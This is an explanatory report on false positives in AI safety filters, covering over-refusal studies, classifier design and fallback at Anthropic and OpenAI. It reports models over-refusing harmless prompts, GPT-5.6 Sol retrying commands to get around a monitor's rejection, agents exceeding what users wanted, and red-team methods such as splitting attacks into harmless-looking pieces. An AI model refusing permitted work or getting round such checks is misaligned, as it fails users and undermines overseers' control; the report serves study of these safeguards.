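Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found almost no such link. Their audit of May 2026 used four test sets and 21 models whose weights anyone can download, and two of those models also judged the responses, more than 7 million in all. They compared how often each model refused harmless prompts with how often it gave unsafe answers to harmful ones. If models had bought safety with over-refusal, the correlation would have been clearly negative. It was −0.032, which is practically zero. Four of the models show how much they varied on OR-Bench's prompts:

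| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

The two studies' results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies define safety differently. Cui and colleagues counted only a refusal as a safe response to a harmful prompt, so both of their measurements partly reflect how readily a model refuses prompts of any kind. Al Hasan and Biswas also counted a harmless reply as safe.

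Their near-zero correlation is also fragile. Airavata did badly on both measures, and without it the figures in their table give a correlation of about −0.4. The two judge models' ratings of which answers were unsafe also had a correlation of only 0.36, compared with 0.99 for over-refusal, and that much noise tends to push any correlation toward zero.

The commercial models of August 2026 look more like those in OR-Bench. In Jordan's tests, Haiku 4.5 refused the largest share of OR-Bench's hard set and of HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests (98.4%). Opus 5 refused 23.6% of the hard set and 94.3% of HarmBench, including its filter's blocks. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3 Flash themselves refused less than 10% of the hard set, but also only 71.2% and 82.2% of HarmBench. Six models are too few for a reliable correlation, but models that refuse more harmful requests still usually refuse more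 harmless ones. The link isn't inevitable, since Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both kinds of request.

### How training causes false refusals

In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to refuse harmful prompts and measured their refusals during training. As the models refused more harmful prompts, they also refused more harmless prompts that resembled them. By the end, two of the models resisted more than 90% of the harmful prompts but refused more than 20% of the harmless lookalikes.

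The researchers think over-refusal happens because training a model on one prompt also changes its behavior on prompts it processes in a similar way. The model handles a question about killing a computer process much like one about killing a person, so learning to refuse the violent question makes it more likely to refuse the innocent one. Before safety training, they added a stage that teaches the model to represent the two kinds of prompt more differently. In their tests, this reduced over-refusal while keeping the benefits of the safety training.

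The wording of the refusals in the training data matters as well. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, a study from September 2026, split each training refusal into a stock sentence, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and an explanation of what is wrong with the request. They then trained four models on different combinations and tested them on XSTest and other prompts. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

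| Refusals in the training data | Harmless XSTest questions answered |
|---|---|
| Stock sentence, then explanation | 39% |
| Stock sentence only | 48% |
| Explanation only | 71% |
| Explanation only, naming the specific request | 80% |

Moving the stock sentence from the beginning to the end also raised the share of answered questions from 39% to 60%. Kim and Kim think that repeating the same sentence teaches a model to associate refusal with alarming words, whereas an explanation forces it to learn what makes a request harmful.

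Removing the stock sentence left the model's compliance with harmful requests at 2% on one test but raised it from 2% to 6% on another. The experiments also used only 256 safety examples per model, far fewer than a company would use, so the effect on a commercial model could be different. Still, they suggest that some over-refusal comes from careless training data, and that a company can fix this without deciding to let more harmful requests through.

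### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The studies above mostly test models rather than separate filters. Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for a filter, in two versions. Sharma and colleagues built the first version like this:

1. They wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of allowed and forbidden content. The version for chemical weapons allows explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals.
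2. A model without training to refuse harmful requests wrote sample requests and answers for every item on the list.
3. They multiplied these samples by translating them, rephrasing them and disguising them as known jailbreaks do.
4. They trained one classifier to check prompts and another to check answers, using these samples and a pool of ordinary harmless text.
5. In use, the second classifier scores the answer after every token and cuts it off once the score passes a threshold.

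When the researchers left out the list of allowed content, the classifiers caught far fewer attacks at the same limit on false positives, because they had not learned to distinguish harmful chemistry from ordinary chemistry.

The paper's two best-known results come from different systems. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered them up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all of a set of forbidden questions. Nobody found one in more than 3,000 hours. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, which would have made it unusable as a product.

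The 0.38% comes from a later system that covered only chemical weapons. On a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The researchers tested this system with automatically generated jailbreak attempts rather than a crowd of human attackers. It stopped over 95% of the attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. Applying the improved method to the prototype's broader list of weapons raised the false-positive rate to about 1.74%.

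The 2026 version works in two stages. Cunningham and colleagues start with a linear probe, a simple formula that checks the model's internal activity for signs of harmful content as the model writes. The model produces this activity anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation and can screen all traffic. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a stronger classifier, a version of Haiku 4.5 that Anthropic trained for this task. The system then averages the two scores, giving the probe slightly more weight, and refuses only if the average is too high.

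Anthropic tested this for a month on real traffic to its Sonnet 4.5 model in a shadow deployment, in which the system makes decisions in the background without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system would have refused 0.05% of queries. Out of a million queries, about 55,000 would get the second check and 500 would be refused. The 500 include any real attacks, so the number of false positives is somewhat lower. Because the system didn't actually refuse anyone, the test couldn't measure what people would have done after a refusal.

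Much of the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% probably comes from differences between the two measurements. When Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the older design, it refused 0.073% of production traffic, about half again as much as the new system's 0.05%. Two intermediate designs refused less than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%. Anthropic accepted slightly more refusals in exchange for a system that needed far less computing power and was harder to break.

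Human testers found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak in the final system after about 1,736 hours and roughly 198,000 attempts. That is about 0.005 serious weaknesses per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for the older design, although a rate based on a single discovery is very uncertain. Failing to find a universal jailbreak also doesn't prove that none exists. Experts outside the bounty program found some in one of the intermediate designs after the program's participants had found none.

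### Who gets stopped?

Block rates differ widely between professions, which an average over all traffic doesn't show. Sharma and colleagues ran their chemical-weapons filter on 1,000 chats about chemistry. The model refused 3.6% of them, and the filter blocked a further 3.4%, about nine times the increase in refusals in general traffic. At a rate of 3.4%, the filter has an even chance of blocking a chemist at least once in 20 such chats.

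Filters wrongly block experts more often than beginners. The filter blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. The researchers think their classifiers were too weak at advanced chemistry to tell harmless questions from harmful ones. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, so the problem may shrink as the technology improves. But Cunningham and colleagues noticed that their low-compute probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers they compared it with, so scientists' requests probably still get a second check more often than other users' do.

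Security workers sometimes have legitimate requests refused. The older models in a cyberdefense competition refused 12.2% of legitimate requests. Biologists had an even harder time when Fable 5 launched, because almost all of biology was inside its safety margin.

Clinicians who write about self-harm probably run into the same problem, but there is less evidence about them. XSTest's 25 requests for definitions include "What is suicide?" Llama 2 fully refused 40% of the 25, while GPT-4 refused only one. *HealMed* (2026) tested four models on 400 open-ended medical questions in each of nine languages. Overall refusal rates ranged from zero for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.44% for GPT-4o. Of GPT-4o's roughly 16 refusals, 14 were in Swahili or Zulu and none were in English.

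Models seldom refuse general medical questions, at least in English. A psychiatrist's notes about a patient's suicide attempt are harder for filters to judge, because they describe methods and intentions in the same words a person in danger might use.

Sometimes a word for a group of people triggers the refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, almost twice its overall rate on the same test. A related model, Llama-3-8B, refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. Safety training meant to protect a group can thus make a model less useful to people in that group.

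### What a count of refusals leaves out

A benchmark gives every refusal the same weight, whether the user wanted to gut a fish or stop an intruder in a hospital's network. But $D$, the loss from a wrongful block, is far greater in the hospital case.

Most benchmarks also stop at the first refusal, while a real user can try again. Jordan sent the refused benign prompts, unchanged, to the same models four more times. Depending on the model, 2% to 15% of the prompts got a mixture of answers and refusals. Looser ways of counting raised the highest figure to about a third. The models were still usually consistent, so repeating a question word for word does not reliably get around a false positive. A person would probably rephrase the question, which Jordan did not test.

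Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied whether refusals made real users less likely to continue a chat. Because models answer partly at random, the same model may refuse one prompt and answer a nearly identical one. Kireyev used this as a natural experiment, comparing how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer. The logs came from two public collections of chats with models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In 7 of the 13 samples with enough data, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue. The other 6 showed no clear effect.

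People who send risky prompts often leave early whatever the model does, so comparisons that ignore what users asked can badly overstate how many leave because of a refusal. Users of Koala, an older model, were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal, but the gap shrank to 3 points once Kireyev accounted for what they had asked.

The study covers all refusals of risky prompts, including correct ones, so it doesn't isolate the harm from false positives. Users who continued after a refusal didn't necessarily get the help they needed. In a sample of GPT-3.5 Turbo chats, 78% of the messages that users wrote after a refusal repeated or escalated the request. Presumably some of these users wanted a legitimate answer and others were trying to break the model's safeguards. Users who left may have given up or found the answer elsewhere within a minute. To measure the harm, a company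 would have to find out whether users finished their task and how much longer it took.

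## What does a blocked user lose, and how much does a weaker model's answer save?

Benchmarks give a first estimate of how much a weaker model's answer saves. In June 2026, the testing company Vals AI tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the model's safety filter blocked many of them. When Vals AI let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer the blocked questions, the two models together scored 93.18% and ranked second on the company's leaderboard. When it counted every blocked question as a failure, the score fell to 55.56%, or 94th place. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives both scores.

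Fallback therefore saved about 38 points on questions that often set off the filter. On Vals AI's overall index it saved only 0.22 points, because most of its tasks never set off the filter. Anyone who looked only at the overall index would conclude that outright blocking barely hurt users.

Fallback saved less on longer work. Agents' Last Exam tests AI agents on long tasks with checkable results. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone and 17.6% of those on which its filter brought in Opus 4.8. If the filter had ended those tasks instead, their pass rate would have been zero, so fallback kept about three quarters of the pass rate Fable 5 achieved alone. This estimate is rough because the two groups contain different tasks, and one group may have been harder.

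Let $V$ be the value of the stronger model's answer to a legitimate user, $W$ the value of the weaker model's answer, and $c$ the trouble of switching. If the user has no other source of help, a drop costs them $V$ and a fallback costs them

$$V - W + c$$

Fallback then saves $W - c$. For an exam question that both models can answer, $W$ is close to $V$, so the user loses little more than a moment. But users often do have another source of help, since anyone at a keyboard can paste the same question into the weaker model. Automatic fallback mostly saves them a minute of work. It matters far more for a program that runs overnight, because nobody is there to try another model.

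### The launch of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It gave a small group of security organizations the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, under the name Mythos 5. When Fable 5's filters associated a request with cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, the request went to Opus 4.8 and the user got a notice. Anthropic argued that users have a far better experience with an answer from Opus than with an outright refusal. It reported that this rerouting happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

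SecurityBrief US quotes a security practitioner who mistook the 5% figure for a false positive rate and had seen legitimate security prompts set off the filters much more often. But the 5% includes requests that the filter was right to stop, and it is an average over everyone who used the model. Fable 5 refused nearly all of the biology and cybersecurity questions that Vals AI gave it. Even if every session had carried the same 5% risk of a fallback, someone with 20 sessions would have had a 64% chance of at least one.

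Biologists lost the most, because the model was much better than its substitute at their work. In blind comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time. The company's protein designers said Mythos 5 made parts of their work about ten times faster. A biologist who paid for Fable 5 was paying for a model with these abilities but usually got Opus 4.8 instead.

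Developers who used Fable 5 through Anthropic's API, which lets their own software call the model, did not get a fallback by default. Their program received a refusal, with a reason, unless they had set up a second model. In *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, a guide for these developers, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) warn that every call needs the fallback setting. A "retry" button that builds its own request can easily leave it out. The same false positive could therefore lead to a fallback answer in Anthropic's app and a dropped request in another developer's app.

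### The safeguard that users could not see

Anthropic described the hidden safeguard mentioned earlier only in the system card, a long document about the model's safety, and not in the launch announcement. The safeguard applied to "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models, such as designing AI chips or developing the software that trains these models on many computers at once. Anthropic handled distillation separately, with a fallback that was visible to users from the first day.

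When the system detected such work, Fable 5 would keep answering, but less effectively. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces the original wording, according to which Anthropic could make the model less effective by changing the prompt, altering the model's internal activity as it wrote, or giving it a small amount of extra training. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Willison (2026) thought this was the first time Anthropic had announced a silent intervention of this kind.

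Anthropic gave two reasons for restricting this work. It feared speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards, and its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models. Anthropic later gave a third reason, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*. It did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to get more out of their AI chips.

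The company expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If those organizations had sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have weakened the answers to around 30% of their requests. They probably sent much more, so the real share would have been lower. Still, the harm would have fallen on a few groups that relied on the model for this work.

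### Why a hidden filter can be narrower

Anthropic apologized and dropped the secrecy within two days. It explained its original choice in a June 11 statement, which a forum user called frb posted as *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. A visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to withstand probing. A hidden one can target a narrower range of requests, so Anthropic could release the model quickly with very few false positives. The replacement, a visible fallback to Opus 4.8, would cause more false positives while the company improved the classifiers.

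If a safeguard notifies users when it fires, each notice helps an attacker search for wording that gets through. The UK's AI Security Institute has automated this search and used it to break earlier Anthropic classifiers. A company can stop this by widening the filter so that small changes in wording no longer get around it, but a wider filter also catches more innocent requests. An attacker who gets a slightly worse answer instead of a notice can't easily tell whether the filter fired or the model did badly.

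Silently weakening answers might not fool a determined rival. One commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* expected a well-funded state to work out the pattern within hours. Another doubted this, because a rival who had never seen the model's full abilities would have nothing to compare the weakened answers with. The post also raises the question of why, if silence is more robust, Anthropic didn't use it against cyberattacks and biological weapons, where a leak would be worse. The June 11 statement suggests that Anthropic used silence so it could release the model before a robust visible safeguard was ready.

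### What critics said about silence

Critics objected to the hidden safeguard mainly because nobody could contest it. mkotlikov, in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, points out that people can work around a visible refusal but cannot detect a silent loss of quality. Anthropic would have suffered too, because users' reports of wrongful blocks help it correct its classifiers. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* adds that a company could gradually widen a hidden filter, and outsiders would notice only that the model seemed to be getting worse.

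People whose requests the system never flagged also feared hidden weakening. Much research on AI safety involves training or modifying language models, so it looks like the work Anthropic wanted to restrict. The post's author talked to friends in the field. Almost none of them could tell whether their projects would set off the safeguard, and they hesitated to use Fable 5 at all. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports another worry, that users had paid for a model that was not doing what they expected.

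These objections don't settle whether a visible filter with more false positives is better than a hidden one. Suppose a hidden filter wrongly affects 10 people, and each loses an eight-hour day to a subtly bad answer. A visible filter wrongly affects 100 people, and each loses five minutes switching models. The hidden filter wastes 80 hours in total and the visible one about 8. But if the 100 people need the stronger model and lose more than 48 minutes each without it, the visible filter does more harm in total. Anthropic's trade-off therefore depends on how good the substitute model is, as well as on the number of mistakes.

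Some users disliked the visible version too. In reply to the announcement, one wrote that anyone who wanted an answer from Opus would have asked Opus, and that after an automatic switch they had to stop the reply, change the model back and retry. Another was pleased, because silent changes had made it impossible to test their own work. A commenter on the blog post had been checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper when the system switched to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 did the work well enough that the commenter would not have known about the switch without the notice.

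A notice in the app may not reach everyone. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded switches in a separate log at the time, so testers had to search the log to find out which model had done the work. In the API, if the filter fired before any text appeared, the stream began with the weaker model's answer. Bricken and colleagues tell developers to check the usage record, which always lists the model that replied. If a developer doesn't tell customers which model replied, those customers are in much the same position as users of the hidden safeguard, except that they get the best answer the weaker model can give.

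### A stricter filter in July and a narrower one in August

The June 12 export controls barred only foreign nationals from using Fable 5, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time. All users therefore lost access to the model until July 1, including the great majority who had never set off a filter.

The model came back with the stricter cybersecurity classifier, which blocked the Amazon researchers' technique over 99% of the time but flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic did not say how many more. The flagged requests went to Opus 4.8, which had produced the same demonstration attack in the company's own tests. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and might refuse, but if it answered, the classifier would only have changed which model helped the user.

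Programmers probably lost little when the flagged request was a small bug fix, but they could lose much more in the middle of a large job. Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5 had completed in a day a change across 50 million lines of code that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. If a false positive moves such a job to a weaker model partway through, that model has to continue work it might not have been able to start.

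Biology users waited until August 7 for a narrower filter. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail and asked internal and outside experts to comment on the changes. It then retrained the classifier and checked that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. In the company's tests, the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%.

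The update eliminated about 85% of earlier fallbacks. Most of the benefit went to people with everyday questions about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork, and to health professionals doing clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Users with easy questions had lost the least from fallbacks, because a weaker model could usually answer them, so the update probably recovered much less than 85% of the value biology users had been losing.

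Blocked users also lost less once the fallback model improved. By August, biology requests were falling back to the newer Opus 5, which *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes as cheaper than Fable 5 and better at many tasks, so a user with an ordinary question may have lost nothing by the switch.

### How fallback works in Opus 5 and Opus 5.5

Anthropic later applied the same system to its Opus models. The response depends on both the topic and the model, as Anthropic explains to users:

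| What the filter detects | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk cybersecurity work, such as writing attack code or breaking into systems to test them | Falls back to Opus 4.8 | Falls back to Opus 4.8 |
| Dual-use biology, such as virology or toxicology | No fallback; safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.8 | Falls back to Opus 5 |
| Some work on frontier language models | No fallback | Falls back to Opus 5 |
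| Attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning | Blocked outright | Blocked outright |

The outright block is stricter than how distillation was handled when Fable 5 launched. Falling back to another model would help little, though, because that model can't supply Opus 5.5's reasoning. Users can still ask Opus 5.5 to explain an idea or why it did something.

After a fallback, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. An early false positive therefore does more harm than a late one, because the weaker model then answers more of the user's questions. Switching back may not help, because the filter checks the earlier messages again and the same sentence can set it off several questions later. The user can edit that message or copy the useful parts into a new conversation, but a new conversation means rebuilding the context.

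The option to pause instead of switching automatically suits someone who would rather reword a question than have a weaker model change their files. It is a bad choice for an agent that works overnight, because the job may sit idle until morning.

Blocked requests can also cost money. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic didn't charge for requests it blocked before the model produced any output. By September 2026, it charged for such requests on Opus 5 and 5.5 if the biology, distillation or frontier-development filter blocked them, but not if the cybersecurity filter did. If any filter stops a reply partway through, the user pays for the input and the text already delivered. The weaker model's answer costs extra, at that model's rate.

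Anthropic says the charges are meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that they apply to the categories with the lowest false positive rates. Charging makes it more expensive to probe a filter thousands of times. At $10 per million input tokens, Fable 5's launch price, a blocked request with 50,000 tokens of documents would cost 50 cents before any discounts, and 20 attempts would cost $10. But even with a low false positive rate, most of the people charged may be innocent, as in the earlier example of a filter whose alarms were mostly false.

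Anthropic does refund one cost of switching models. Its service stores a processed copy of a long conversation so that the model doesn't have to reprocess it all at every turn, but a second model can't use the first one's copy. Creating a new copy normally costs 1.25 or 2 times the usual input price. For fallbacks from Fable 5, Anthropic instead charged a tenth of the usual input price, as if the copy already existed. Developers who handled the fallback themselves had to claim this discount within five minutes.

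### OpenAI's rerouting in early 2026

OpenAI responded similarly a few months before Anthropic. In early 2026, it rerouted suspected cybersecurity requests from GPT-5.3-Codex, its most capable coding model at the time, to the older GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) warned that the company's automated monitoring might affect developers and security professionals while it adjusted its classifiers.

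GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity, a level for models that could remove existing obstacles to large-scale attacks. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached this level but could not rule it out. The model scored 90% on a test of finding and exploiting flaws in web applications, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had judged to be below High. The two models did equally well on a set of professional hacking challenges.

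Those scores are for the coding version of GPT-5.2, not the general model that received the rerouted requests. They do show that a model that needs a special safeguard may be only slightly more capable than one that doesn't. If a fallback model is almost as capable as the original, honest users and attackers both lose little when their requests are rerouted to it.

OpenAI seems to have since moved away from this approach. For its later GPT-5.6 models, it describes delayed answers and temporary limits on accounts. A legitimate user who passes the extra checks gets the stronger model's full answer after a delay. With fallback, the user gets an answer at once, but gets the better one only if they find a way back to the stronger model.

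### When the weaker model is too weak, or not weak enough

The gap between the stronger and weaker models on a task determines both how much an honest user loses and how much help an attacker is denied. Fallback therefore works best when the false positives are easy tasks and the real attacks are hard ones. A student who asks how viruses copy themselves gets a good answer from either model, while someone trying to design a virus gets much less help from the weaker one. A virologist with a legitimate project loses the most, because the project needs the same ability that fallback is meant to withhold.

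A company may therefore need different substitutes for different topics. Fable 5.1, released in September, sent flagged biology requests to Opus 5 but flagged cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8. One likely reason is that Opus 5 would still give a suspected attacker too much help. When Anthropic tested whether models could turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, Opus 5 succeeded in 52.4% of attempts and Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1, succeeded in 98.0%.

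The earlier method of comparing expected harm shows how much this matters. Let $F$ be the loss to a legitimate user from a fallback, and $g$ the share of a leak's harm that the weaker model can still cause. The expected cost of fallback is then

$$(1-p)F + pgL$$

where $p$ is still the chance that the item is harmful and $L$ the cost of a leak. Take $L = 1{,}000{,}000$ and a loss of 10 from a wrongful drop, as before, and suppose that fallback reduces the user's loss to 2. If the weaker model can't help an attacker at all, fallback is always better than dropping. If it can cause 0.1% of the harm, fallback is better only while $p$ is below about 0.8%. If it can cause 1% of the harm, the limit falls to about 0.08%. When the stakes are this high, even a little dangerous ability in the weaker model can outweigh everything that fallback saves for honest users.

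However, $g$ should include only the harm that the fallback adds. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains the arrangement by saying that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. If it could complete them, dropping the requests would hardly help, because attackers could select Opus 4.8 from the menu instead. The danger would come from releasing Opus 4.8 without adequate safeguards, not from the fallback.

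An attacker can gain more if the weaker model builds on the stronger one's work. When a filter stopped Fable 5 mid-reply, the API kept the partial text and let Opus 4.8 continue from it. The filter is supposed to stop the reply before the text becomes dangerous, but the weaker model still gets a better start than it could have written alone.

Outside testers at Trajectory Labs have deliberately combined a stronger model, Fable 5.1, with less capable ones. They spent about 74 hours trying to get working attacks out of Fable 5.1 and never succeeded with that model alone. In ten sessions, they split the job into harmless-looking requests, such as explaining a type of flaw or writing a small utility, and did not tell Fable 5.1 what the pieces were for. Four of these sessions produced a working attack, and each time a less capable model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that less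 capable models could have produced comparable results without Fable 5.1's help, in which case the stronger model added little.

Fallback can also make the system behave slightly worse in ways unrelated to dangerous knowledge. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with its filters and fallbacks on, it found small declines on several measures of good behavior, because the older fallback models were somewhat more likely to comply with misuse. The company regarded the declines as minor because those models were also less able to cause serious harm. A fallback model needs its own safeguards, as well as being weak at the dangerous task, because it receives the requests that the first filter rated most suspicious.

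## What does it cost to hold content for a second check?

A hold can last seconds if another program checks the content, minutes if a person has to approve it, or days if it joins a queue. A slower check is more of a burden, but it isn't always better. In one large test, people asked to approve an AI agent's commands caught far fewer dangerous ones than an automated check did.

### Seconds: another program checks

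OpenAI's delayed streaming is the simplest kind of short hold. OpenAI suggests that developers show a loading spinner while the extra checks run, and a legitimate user may notice nothing else. The description of this delay as "lower-consequence" is fair, because the next measure on the company's list, for a high-confidence violation, is to block the user's identifier completely.

A pause can also come in the middle of an answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes how this works in Sol and Terra, the two larger models of that family:

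1. While the model writes, classifiers monitor patterns in its internal activity.
2. If the patterns suggest that harmful content may be coming, the service stops sending text to the user.
3. A separate check decides whether the content really is harmful.
4. If it is, the service blocks the rest of the answer. If not, the text starts flowing again.

The pause lets OpenAI make the first classifier very sensitive, because a false alarm delays the user only briefly. Suppose it wrongly interrupts 10,000 answers out of a million. If each pause lasts five seconds, users lose about 14 hours in total. If the service dropped those answers instead, and each user spent five minutes finding another way to get one, they would lose about 833 hours.

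Those are invented numbers, because OpenAI gives neither a typical delay nor a false positive rate alongside its description. It does give the recall of its monitoring system, meaning the share of harmful items that the system catches:

| Topic | Checking the prompt | Checking the answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

OpenAI filled this test with difficult cases, so the system may well catch a larger share of ordinary misuse. Still, the cybersecurity figures show that a second check can add little to the first. If the two checks made mistakes independently, both would miss the same item only about 5% of the time (25.1% × 20.2%). Assuming that "overall" counts anything either check caught, both missed 19.4% of items. Checking the prompt as well as the answer added less than one percentage point to the share caught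 by checking the answer alone, presumably because the same disguises fool both checks.

In the earlier example, the reviewer missed 5% of harmful items, and dropping an item became better than holding it once the chance of harm passed 13.7%. With a miss rate of 19.4%, that threshold falls to about 4%. A fast check with low recall is therefore suitable only for items that are probably harmless.

OpenAI's new safeguards also blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cybersecurity activity as those for its previous models. The company expected this to inconvenience some legitimate users, so it let people in ChatGPT and Codex retry blocked prompts on a less capable model.

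For business customers whose data OpenAI has agreed not to retain, the pause on a suspicious cybersecurity request can also produce an error after part of the answer has arrived, according to OpenAI. A program that has already started using that part then has to handle an incomplete answer.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, kept the pause in the middle of answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test by SecureBio, an outside group that evaluates biological risks. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of the harmless requests, compared with 1% for Sol. The test counts the model's own refusals as well as the filter's blocks, so the pause may have had little to do with either increase.

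### Minutes: a person approves an agent's actions

An agent can delete files, send emails and spend money, so a filter that checks only its text may act too late. The usual safeguard is to hold each risky action until a person approves it. OpenAI trained its ChatGPT agent to ask before it bought something or sent an email. In tests for OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the agent asked in 91% of the cases where it should have, and in every case involving a financial transaction. OpenAI considered the 91% figure an underestimate. When the agent was logged in to something sensitive, such as a bank account, it also paused if the user became inactive or left the conversation.

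So agents usually ask when they should, but people often approve without looking. Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask for approval by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To find out whether users were paying attention, Anthropic had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers a coding task. Partway through, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. In 800 cases, the classifier blocked a command that the tester had approved, and the reverse happened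 in only six.

The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also had a reason to promote the classifier, which it was about to make the default. But even if real users were three times as careful, they would still miss most of the dangerous commands.

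A reviewer who misses 86.4% of harmful items can make holding worse than not holding. In the earlier example, where a leak costs 1,000, allow-and-flag costs $800p$ because later action prevents a fifth of the harm. Holding with this reviewer costs more than $864p$ once the review and the delay are included. This assumes nobody checks an item again after the reviewer approves it, which seems realistic because approval is normally final.

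Users also get rid of approval requests when there are too many of them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that approved some commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with approval requests switched off. A company that asks about everything to be safe may therefore lead many users to switch the requests off entirely.

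Anthropic's replacement, called auto mode, lets routine actions through and sends the rest to the classifier. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* says that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some code hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the code's history.

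According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, researchers from two universities found a much higher miss rate, 81%, on tasks they had deliberately made ambiguous. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to important systems.

People seem to consider some questions more carefully than others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before it starts work, compared with 3% of requests to approve single actions. Part of the difference may come from taste, since a user can reject a plan that is safe. Still, a user probably gives more thought to one question about a whole plan than to the fiftieth question about a command.

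### When the pause itself does damage

Suppose an agent is moving a shop's customer records to a new database. It has connected the website to the new database but copied only half of the records when a safety monitor pauses it. Half of the customers can't log in until someone finishes the move or reverses it. The same pause would have been harmless an hour earlier, before the agent had changed anything.

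An agent can also do damage by waiting. If it asks at 4:30 for permission to pay an invoice that is due at 5:00, and the user is in a meeting until 6:00, the user owes a late fee.

False alarms are especially disruptive in long jobs. If a filter wrongly blocks 0.4% of actions, an agent that takes 200 actions has about a 55% chance of at least one false block. If every block ended the job, more than half of such jobs would fail because of a false alarm. Auto mode therefore rejects only the suspicious action and tells the agent to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it asks the user. If no user is available, the service ends the run.

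This approach relies on the agent accepting the rejection. OpenAI has a similar system for Codex, in which a second agent judges requests to act outside a restricted area of the computer. OpenAI keeps the two roles separate because an agent trying to finish a task is under pressure to treat approval as one more obstacle. In a test of how models react to a rejection, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around it 7.3% of the time at its highest reasoning setting, mostly by retrying a similar command, while GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around it.

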